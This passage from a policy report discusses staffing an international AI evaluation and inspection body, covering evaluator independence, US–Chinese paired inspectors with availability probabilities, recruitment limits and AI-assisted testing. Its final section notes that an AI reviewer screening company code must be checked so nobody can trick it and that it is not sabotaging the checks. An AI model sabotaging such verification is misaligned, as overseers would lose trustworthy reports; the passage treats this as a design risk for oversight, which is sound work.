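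The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could found an evaluation or verification body without the United States and China. It should hire citizens of non-member states, much as Britain's AI Security Institute hires foreign nationals, because excluding them would rule out most of the leading specialists. Siddhi Pal, an AI policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is "very small". At least two people left the EU AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

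The rule that companies can't choose their evaluators would probably fail first. A coalition can threaten to keep a model out of its markets, but it can't order an American company to open its offices or give early access to a model. The company could welcome evaluators it liked and take weeks to answer the others, without objecting to anyone. The body should therefore record how long each evaluator waits. If evaluators who had written critical reports waited 40 days on average and the others waited 15, the company would in effect be choosing its evaluators.

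Under a US–Chinese arrangement with paired inspectors, each country would supply 30 of the 60 inspectors, six in each speciality, and a team would consist of five pairs. Limits per nationality would no longer make sense. The right to refuse four people per speciality would be the rule most likely to fail. It works when a speciality has 12 inspectors of many nationalities, but refusing four of a single country's six would leave only two.

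Suppose each inspector has a 60% chance of being free on a given day. If no inspectors are refused, there is a 96% chance that each side has at least one inspector free in each of the five specialities. If the United States refused four of the six Chinese inspectors in each speciality, that chance would fall to 41% for visits to American sites. It would be 93% if the United States could refuse only one per speciality, so the treaty should set that limit.

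Failure would be easy to see because the two governments would refuse people in matching numbers, within days of each other, regardless of what those people had done. Pairs might also start to disagree because each inspector was defending their own country. A few inspectors from other countries could help by writing a separate account of each disagreement. They would also give the rest of the world some evidence besides the two governments' word, as the IAEA does for Brazil and Argentina.

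A more serious gap in MIRI's draft in this setting is that the Executive Council must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site by consensus, and initially only the United States and China sit on it. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and no staffing rule can make up for that.

### If the leading states stay out

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything like an IAEA for AI. More governments have called for international oversight since then, but the United States has continued to build its own system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

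A body could start with work that needs nobody's permission. Its evaluators could download models with published weights and pay for ordinary access to many others. The rules for evaluators would then work almost unchanged. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar gradual path, from the network of institutes and the AI summits to an international agency that eventually tries out inspections of data centres.

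This answers the objection for released models only. Adan and colleagues found that none of the five African benchmarking projects in their study had documented access to proprietary models before release, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. Verification depends even more on the leading states, because much of what inspectors would need to see is in the United States and China. Even willing governments may hesitate if their companies object. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. So a coalition should train perhaps ten inspectors and wait for an agreement before hiring the other 50.

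### If a few companies employ most of the experts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. The 5,000 figure is rough. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' announcements and papers, then rounded up generously to account for companies that publish no such lists. On that estimate, the body's 120 evaluators would equal 2.4% of the companies' technical staff.

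People can find faults in a model without being able to build one, and governments have already hired well over 100 technical people for this kind of work. The EU's AI Office expects about 40 more contract openings in 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals (DG CONNECT, 2026). Hiring 120 evaluators over several years therefore looks possible if the body can pay more than the normal UN scale.

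The easiest people to recruit would be those who already test models for governments, but the British institute's 90 technical staff and the EU safety unit's 40 total only about 130. If the new body hired 60 of them, national testing would suffer badly. The body should therefore grow slowly and train many of its own evaluators.

The reply is weaker for verification. Spotting a forbidden training method hidden in millions of lines of code probably requires recent experience of similar work, and most people with that experience work for the companies under inspection. The two-year ban on inspecting a former employer would help keep inspectors independent, but their knowledge would become less current in the meantime.

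### If AI does the testing

AI already does part of this work. In the network's third exercise, models judged other models' behaviour, and Scher's list of 28 measures includes having AI systems screen companies' code for forbidden research. An AI reviewer could report only the violations it found, which would reveal fewer trade secrets than having a human read everything. According to Scher, inspectors would have to make sure the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing AI, and that it was competent and not trying to sabotage the checks.

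The NAAIMES network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. If people and the AI judge disagree on about 10% of answers, a random sample of 384 is enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within three percentage points. At five minutes an answer, checking the sample takes 32 hours. Because AI judges' reliability varies between languages, nine languages would need nine samples and about 290 hours, which is only two months' work for one person.

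The guidance also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily. Deciding what to test would remain a human job for some time, and governments would still care who did it and which country's model did the judging. China has good reason to distrust an American AI judge that scores Chinese models, and the United States has just as good reason to distrust a Chinese judge that scores American ones. The body should use at least two judge models from different countries and send their disagreements to evaluators of other nationalities.

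AI could plausibly halve the number of evaluators the body needs, from 120 to 60. The limit on evaluators from any one country would then have to fall from 24 to 12 to stay at 20%, and a single biased or careless evaluator would affect a larger share of the results. On-site inspectors would be harder to replace, because someone still has to check the companies' machines in person.
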